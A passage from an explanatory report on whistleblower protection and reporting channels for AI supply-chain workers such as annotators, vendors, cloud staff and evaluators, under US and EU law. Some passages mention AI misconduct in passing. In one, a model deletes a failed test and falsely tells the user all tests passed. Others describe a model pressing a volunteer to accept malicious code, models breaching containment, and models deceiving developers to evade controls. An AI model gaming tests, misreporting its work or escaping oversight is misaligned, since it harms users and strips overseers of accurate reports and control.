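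Meta's break with Sama shows why this could matter. Sama announced redundancies 48 days after Swedish newspapers published its workers' accounts. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. If such a rule had covered suppliers, Meta would have had to produce evidence that Sama didn't meet its standards, as it said. But the rule might still not have applied, because the workers had spoken to journalists. Most US laws don't protect that, and the EU Directive does so only under its conditions for going public.

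Gitau and colleagues suggest replacing "individual" with "person" in the federal bill, since US law generally counts organisations as persons. METR could then sue a developer that cut off its access in retaliation. A court might struggle to choose a remedy, because double back pay would give nothing to an evaluator that works for free, and an order to restore access would force two organisations to cooperate on secret work. But the bill also allows "any other appropriate remedy", which might include damages or a public finding that the developer retaliated.

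The bill on federal contractors already includes companies in its definition of a "protected individual". It covers a similar relationship, in which a powerful customer, the government, can punish a supplier for reporting a problem. If the bill became law, courts would have to decide what counts as discriminating against a company in reprisal, and lawmakers could use those decisions when writing a later AI law.

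Government contractors also face new pressure not to share information with Congress. An executive order of November 2026 requires them to report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026). The federal AI bill would protect a cloud company's engineer who took a concern to a member of Congress, but the company could lose government business for answering the same member's questions.

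### How widely should the law reach?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came from a group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. It raised the question of whether whistleblower protections should cover contractors and other third parties. It also suggested that lawmakers consider protecting more than reports of lawbreaking, and pointed to cybersecurity, where people already have some protection for reporting risks in good faith.

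LawAI favours protecting whistleblowers outside the developer as well as employees. It sees whistleblower law as a way for the government to gather information without inspecting companies or telling them how to build their models. It considers limiting protection to employees unwise because outside testers and auditors are well placed to discover new risks. SB 53, for example, protects some of the people who run a developer's internal tests but none of the outsiders who check those tests.

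The loss of trade secrets is one of the main risks of whistleblower protection. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and methods by hiring someone who had access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help others to reproduce it. Extending protection to people outside the developer would increase these risks, because one vendor may hold several developers' secrets. LawAI would therefore protect only reports to a designated government office that can store the information securely.

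That is a good answer for confidential reports, and it weakens the case for excluding contractors. An annotator who describes a rubric to an official hasn't given it to a competitor. The federal bill also protects reports to any member of Congress, who may have no secure way to handle model weights or instructions for defeating a safeguard. Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Outsiders would find those conditions hard to judge. For example, a contractor who has heard nothing for three months may not know that the developer fixed the problem in the first week.

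Wider whistleblower protection might also make developers less willing to give access to outsiders such as evaluators, since ending the arrangement could then lead to a lawsuit. This is a serious objection to protecting evaluators as organisations, at least while access remains voluntary. It is weaker against protecting their employees, because a developer that wants credible outside testing already has to accept that the testers may find something embarrassing.

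The proposed 90-day presumption would create a problem for data vendors because their projects can end within days, as Katya's did. Many workers who made a report would lose their project within 90 days regardless of the report. A worker who expected to lose their job could also make a weak report to gain protection. Vendors could usually answer such claims by showing that the same project had ended for several hundred people at once, but they would have to keep records and pay lawyers. A shorter period for temporary projects might reduce that cost.

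Congress could avoid some of the difficulty over definitions by borrowing the EU's test, which covers people who learned of the danger through their work. That would include the cloud engineer and the customer's safety officer, whom the written-agreement test probably omits. If Congress also adopted LawAI's limit on who can receive a report, the law would protect more people and expose fewer secrets than the current bill. To protect annotators abroad, Congress would still need to state that the law covers work done in other countries for US developers, and the annotators would need some way to collect compensation there.

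## Which observations could overseers use, and how would they receive them?

Protecting a whistleblower achieves little if nobody can use the report. To use a report, an overseer needs a specific claim, a way to check it, and the power to act on the findings.

If an official is told that xAI used to make annotators skip sexual content and now has them label it, the official can ask for both versions of the instructions. A complaint that Grok is becoming dangerous is too vague to investigate. Whether xAI has to hand over the instructions depends on the law. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, gained the power to demand such information on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

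Evidence too weak to justify a fine may easily be enough for an overseer to ask a question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible responses to ambiguous findings, which range from asking for clarification, through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks, to making a developer switch off some of its chips while inspectors work.

### What each observer can contribute

| Observer | Could start an inquiry | Could corroborate one | Too ambiguous alone |
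|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | A written change in what to label or skip | Project names and dates | One bad output |
| Data vendor | The same worrying rule across hundreds of rubrics | Records of which tasks a developer bought, and when | One odd rubric |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | A training run much larger than the developer declared | Chip counts and running times | A rise in power draw |
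| Chip maker | An order for a building without enough electricity | Sales and shipping records | A chip that stops answering |
| External evaluator | A dangerous ability that others can reproduce | Transcripts of older tests | A test that finds nothing |
| Business customer | Tool logs of a model getting around an access control | The time, prompt and model version of an incident | Worse results after an update |

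An observation can move between these columns as an official learns more. For example, the Israeli defence ministry's storage bills became useful evidence only after *The Guardian* reported what the stored files contained.

Cloud companies and chip makers can mostly help overseers corroborate other evidence, since their records show quantities but not purposes. Annotators and vendors are better placed to warn overseers about a training objective.

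### Who would know about a violation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how one country could check that another is obeying an agreement on AI. It assumes that developers declare what they do with large numbers of chips. Developers could cheat by lying in a declaration or omitting something from it. An appendix lists the people who would probably know about each of these violations.

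| Violation | Who would know on the developer's side | Who would know among data-centre and supplier staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about a declared project, such as its test results | Researchers on the project, officials who order the lie, and engineers who fool the monitoring equipment | Perhaps people who help to tamper with chips or equipment |
| Using a known data centre for an undeclared project | The same groups, and researchers whose legitimate project serves as cover | Staff who oversee or manage the computing cluster |
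| Running a hidden data centre | The same groups, and finance, procurement and legal staff | Construction, maintenance and security workers, suppliers of chips, power and equipment, and people who design and set up the cluster |

Outsiders know more about a violation when it involves more physical work. Suppliers' staff are excellent potential witnesses for an overseer worried about secret computing, because building a large data centre requires electricians. They are poor witnesses to a dishonest safety test, because a handful of people can falsify the result.

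The table leaves out annotators, evaluators and customers because the rules in question concern large-scale computing. Evaluators and customers could still help with the first row. An evaluator who tested a model before release could compare its answers with those a customer gets afterwards, which might show that the developer had released a different model.

Some people have evidence of a violation without realising it. Suppose a developer declares that one of its data halls was idle in May. A technician who replaced overheated parts there that month could contradict the declaration, but only if they had seen it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes letting staff read the declarations that concern their own work, on a supervised computer. Staff would also regularly visit a building that the inspectors control, all for the same length of time, so that the employer couldn't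 tell who had talked. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have roughly 100,000 employees each, so inspectors would have to invite the most relevant people and accept some gaps in coverage.

A government determined to cheat could still restrict the secret to a small, loyal group, and automation would make that easier. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, a 2023 model, not counting Microsoft's staff. If AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer people will witness it, although people will probably still build and maintain the data centres.

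### Combining weak reports

Suppose an official thinks there is a 2% chance that a developer is rewarding its model for hiding mistakes from users, and then receives three reports. A vendor's project manager describes a rubric that deducts marks when the model admits an error. An annotator describes an instruction to prefer answers that don't mention errors. A customer sends logs in which the model deleted a failed test and told the user that everything had passed.

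The strength of each report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the official would be to receive it if the suspicion were true than if it were false. Suppose the ratios are 4 for the manager, 3 for the annotator and 5 for the customer. To combine them, the official first converts the 2% into odds, which are the chance that the suspicion is true divided by the chance that it is false:

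0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0204

The official then multiplies the odds by each ratio and converts the result back into a probability:

0.0204 × 4 × 3 × 5 ≈ 1.22

1.22 / (1 + 1.22) ≈ 55%

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.020 | 2% |
| Manager | 0.082 | 7.5% |
| Manager and annotator | 0.245 | 20% |
| Manager, annotator and customer | 1.22 | 55% |

No single report would have raised the probability above 10%, but together they make the suspicion slightly more likely than not.

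This multiplication works only if the reports are independent, meaning that once you know whether the suspicion is true, one report tells you nothing more about whether the others would arrive. The annotator might work on the manager's project and be describing the same rubric. In that case the annotator's report repeats the manager's and adds nothing, so its ratio is 1 instead of 3:

0.0204 × 4 × 5 ≈ 0.41

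0.41 / (1 + 0.41) ≈ 29%

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured likelihood ratios for reports of this kind. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If that were 0.5%, three independent reports would raise it to only 23%.

The official can find out whether two reports share a source by asking each person which project they worked on, when, and how they learned what they know. This requires a channel that lets the official reply even to people who report anonymously. Asking the developer for the rubric would be sensible whether the answer is 29% or 55%, but a penalty would need firmer evidence, such as the rubric itself.

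### The EU's reporting tools

The AI Office launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes it as open to people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose models, and to providers of AI systems that the Office supervises. They can report in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. They can also answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, and an official would need those answers to distinguish the manager's report from the annotator's.

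AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) explains that contractors, suppliers and people outside the EU can use the tool. An annotator in Nairobi could therefore report a US developer, though it is much less certain that the law would protect them. The Office also welcomes information about activities that might not breach the Act but could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust.

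Three members of staff receive the reports. The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to explain the results within three months, or six in some cases. DeepSeek trained V3 in less than three months, so a developer could finish training a model before the whistleblower learns the results. AIWI, which isn't neutral because it advised the Office on the channel's policies, thinks the confidentiality rules look strong but hasn't been able to verify them in practice.

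The European Commission offers two other routes, and neither allows anonymity. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. They must send a signed form explaining why they qualify and giving enough information to assess the complaint. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the accused developer can see the file when it defends itself. The Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the case. A small company that depends on one developer's model would have reason to hesitate before using this route.

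Any person or organisation can use the last route, which the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* describes. But it covers only certain AI systems, and it excludes complaints that the provider of a general-purpose model has neglected duties such as assessing systemic risks. The volunteer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code had no professional connection with Anthropic and wasn't building a product on its model. If the volunteer wanted to complain that Anthropic had failed to manage the model's risks, none of the three routes would clearly fit.

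### California's portal

California's route is open to everyone but accepts a much narrower range of reports. Members of the public can confidentially report a "critical safety incident" through an online portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The form must ask for the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

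Most outsiders would struggle to give the reasons. A theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists a third kind of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to cases of actual harm before they passed the bill. The act's fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This category doesn't require an injury, but people outside the developer would rarely see such deception happen.

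Few of the warning signs in this supply chain would qualify. Faulty login tasks that teach a model to guess passwords don't injure anyone, and the attack on the open-source project didn't either. The portal is therefore for reporting disasters rather than warnings. Even then, it may not help an outsider much, because the act requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's.

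Davis Wright Tremaine explains that developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if death or injury is imminent. An outsider's report could still be useful if it let Cal OES notice that a developer had missed its deadline.

Neither the Commission nor California appears to have published how many reports its channel has received or what happened as a result. California has to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. Until then, people have to decide whether to trust these channels without knowing what happened to anyone else who used them.

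### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The AI Act also created a panel of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert lets the Commission demand documents, test the model and require the developer to act.

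The panel can issue an alert only if a majority of its members, at least 31 of 60, support it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) then gives the AI Office two weeks to decide whether to act. The panel can also ask the European Commission to obtain information from a developer if a third of its members agree.

The rules don't give the public a way to send the panel a tip, but an evaluator or a cloud engineer could take a concern to a member, since members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative. The panel can also hold hearings, but it has to publish who took part, so hearings don't help anyone who needs to stay anonymous.

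A panel of experts is well suited to judging technical evidence that an ordinary official might misread. Its members include Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluator Apollo Research. Such experience can also create conflicts of interest. Members can't work for or have a contract with a model provider, but the rule doesn't expressly cover contracts between a provider and a member's employer. Members have to declare such interests publicly.

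The panel has had little time to show how useful it is. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts until the AI Office's enforcement powers began a year later. The Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026. In October they met to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, and afterwards they supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that these requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment. The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions no alerts.

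### Advice before reporting

Someone who isn't sure a warning sign is worth reporting can first ask an independent organisation such as AIWI. It connects people with lawyers who work for free, without requiring people to give their names, and with AI experts who can help judge whether the concern is serious. An annotator who has seen one alarming instruction probably needs an expert as much as a lawyer.

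Psst, a non-profit, runs an encrypted "safe" where workers can leave information before they decide whether to report it. Its lawyers look for related deposits, which could connect a vendor's employee and a customer who each hold part of the evidence, if both have heard of the service. Neither Psst nor AIWI can compel a developer to hand over a document.

### What 30 whistleblowers did

Beri and Baker studied past whistleblowers to work out how an AI whistleblower office should operate. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, recording 58 pieces of information from interviews, news reports and academic work.

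At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons. At least a third also appeared to have a grudge, so an office that ignored disgruntled people would have lost many good reports. The most common deterrents were social pressure, fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act, each present in at least 40% of cases. An office can do most about that doubt, by answering people and showing results.

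At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. Half started with someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Between 43% and 57% had their careers damaged, and four received death threats. Only four sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. Famous cases probably understate how many people want to stay anonymous, because a named person makes a better news story.

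The two people who were clearly outsiders were Erin Brockovich, who took on a Californian gas company over polluted water, and Harry Markopolos, who worked for a competitor of the financier Bernard Madoff. Markopolos concluded that Madoff's published returns were too good to be true and began warning the SEC in 2000, but the fraud did not collapse until 2008. He gave the SEC a specific claim that experts could check. The SEC had the power to investigate but failed to use it well, and no reporting channel can fix that on its own.

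Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. They want an AI whistleblower office to pay people a share of any resulting fine, and they want the fines to exceed what a company gains by breaking the law. They would ban employers from retaliating and give witness protection to people who receive threats of violence. The office should accept anonymous tips, protect them from hackers and have enough staff to process them. It should also publicise itself, earn trust by showing that it gets results, and advise people who don't know whether they have grounds to report.

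The advice service would probably help people in the supply chain most, since they are the least likely to know what their evidence means. Rewards would motivate some people more than others. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the fine, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI unless the fines are very large. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30% reward would be $300,000. That is about 15 years' pay for a rater who earns $20 an hour for 20 hours a week, but a senior researcher at a leading developer might earn as much in a few months. If the danger breaks no law, there is no fine, so neither of them would get a reward.

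### Voluntary tips or compulsory reports?

An overseer could also require suppliers to report warning signs instead of relying on volunteers. Banks in the United States already have a similar duty. If a bank suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime, it must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury, normally within 30 days. The bank can't tell the customer about the report, and the law protects the bank from being sued for filing it. Banks and other financial firms file more than four million of these reports a year.

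A similar duty would spare a vendor from deciding whether to accuse its client. But secrecy would protect the vendor less well than it protects a bank, because a developer may know that only one vendor ever saw a particular rubric, while a bank's customer has thousands of transactions that could have prompted a report.

Suspicion is also a harder test for AI suppliers to apply than for banks. Banks have decades of experience with money laundering and long lists of patterns to look for, while nobody has such a list for rubrics. Banks also have a reason to report too much, since they can be punished for missing a crime but rarely for filing a pointless report. If 50 AI suppliers each filed one cautious report a week, an overseer would receive 2,600 a year, most of which would not describe a real problem.

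The duty would therefore work best for things that suppliers can count or easily recognise, with judgements left to volunteers.

| Observation | Compulsory or voluntary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A training run above a set size | Compulsory | The operator can calculate it from existing records |
| A model that attacks a real company during a test | Compulsory | The evaluator can recognise it, and the victim may not know |
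| A broken grader that a vendor sold to several developers | Compulsory | Only the vendor may know who bought it |
| A rubric that seems to reward deception | Voluntary | Its meaning depends on the rest of the training |
| A sudden order for tasks in a sensitive subject | Voluntary | Most such orders have innocent explanations |

Know-your-customer proposals for cloud companies, and the AI Act's duties for deployers, already focus mainly on events and quantities. Extending this approach to evaluators and vendors would give overseers routine facts to check tips against. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says a determined violator could get around documents from data-centre suppliers, so it treats them as a supplement to stronger checks.

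### False alarms

The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people, which shows how much sorting the work requires. Tips that earned no award weren't necessarily worthless, because awards often concern much older tips and a tip can be useful without earning one. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees handle these tips, which would be about 500 to 830 tips each.

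An AI office could face the same pressure with fewer people. Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 140 staff, including 40 who worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The number of complaints can also jump without warning. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, dealt with 3,490 in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before. The Ombudsman attributed the rise partly to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help.

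Beri and Baker answer that false tips do little harm as long as they don't lead to penalties. That is right about honest companies, which have no reason to fear a false tip that brings no penalty, but it underestimates the harm to other whistleblowers, whose reports wait in the same queue. A good form would help more than a restrictive one. If it asked for the document, project and date, an official could discard the vaguest reports in minutes and quickly spot two that described the same rubric.

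### Leaked secrets

Whistleblowers who send files are more likely to expose a developer's training methods to a competitor than those who only describe the files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides should agree in advance on what a whistleblower may disclose, such as a general description of the violation, and should prohibit copying models, data or code.

Existing channels limit who can read the reports and documents they receive. California exempts incident reports from its public-records laws, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. In the EU, only a lead expert and two colleagues see documents that the scientific panel obtains from a developer, and they must first explain how they will keep the documents safe. The AI Office needs a whistleblower's consent before it shares their identity with a third party.

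Still, an office that collected reports from every vendor and cloud company would hold secrets from all the leading developers, as Mercor did before hackers broke in, so it should collect as little as it can. For most inquiries, an official needs to know that a rubric exists and what to ask the developer for, but doesn't need a copy of it.

### Suppliers as surveillance agents

The most serious objection to compulsory reporting is that it could encourage spying. If a cloud company faced a fine for missing a dangerous training run, it would have a reason to read its customers' code. A vendor might record its annotators even more than Scale AI allegedly does. Annotators who review private conversations might feel obliged to report users who had done nothing wrong.

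Lawmakers could avoid much of this by limiting the duty to records that a supplier already keeps for its own business, and by stating that suppliers don't have to search for more. A cloud company would then report chip counts from its bills without opening customers' files. This rule would miss a dangerous model trained on an unremarkable number of chips, but the company's staff would miss it too unless they read what customers upload.

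Developers might also respond by bringing the work in-house. A company that employed its own annotators and built its own data centres would have fewer outsiders who could report to an overseer. To avoid rewarding that choice, the law would have to require the same reports from internal departments as from outside suppliers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which proposes that the EU should also be able to verify developers' claims about their computing and test results for itself. The EU would then depend less on anyone's willingness to report.
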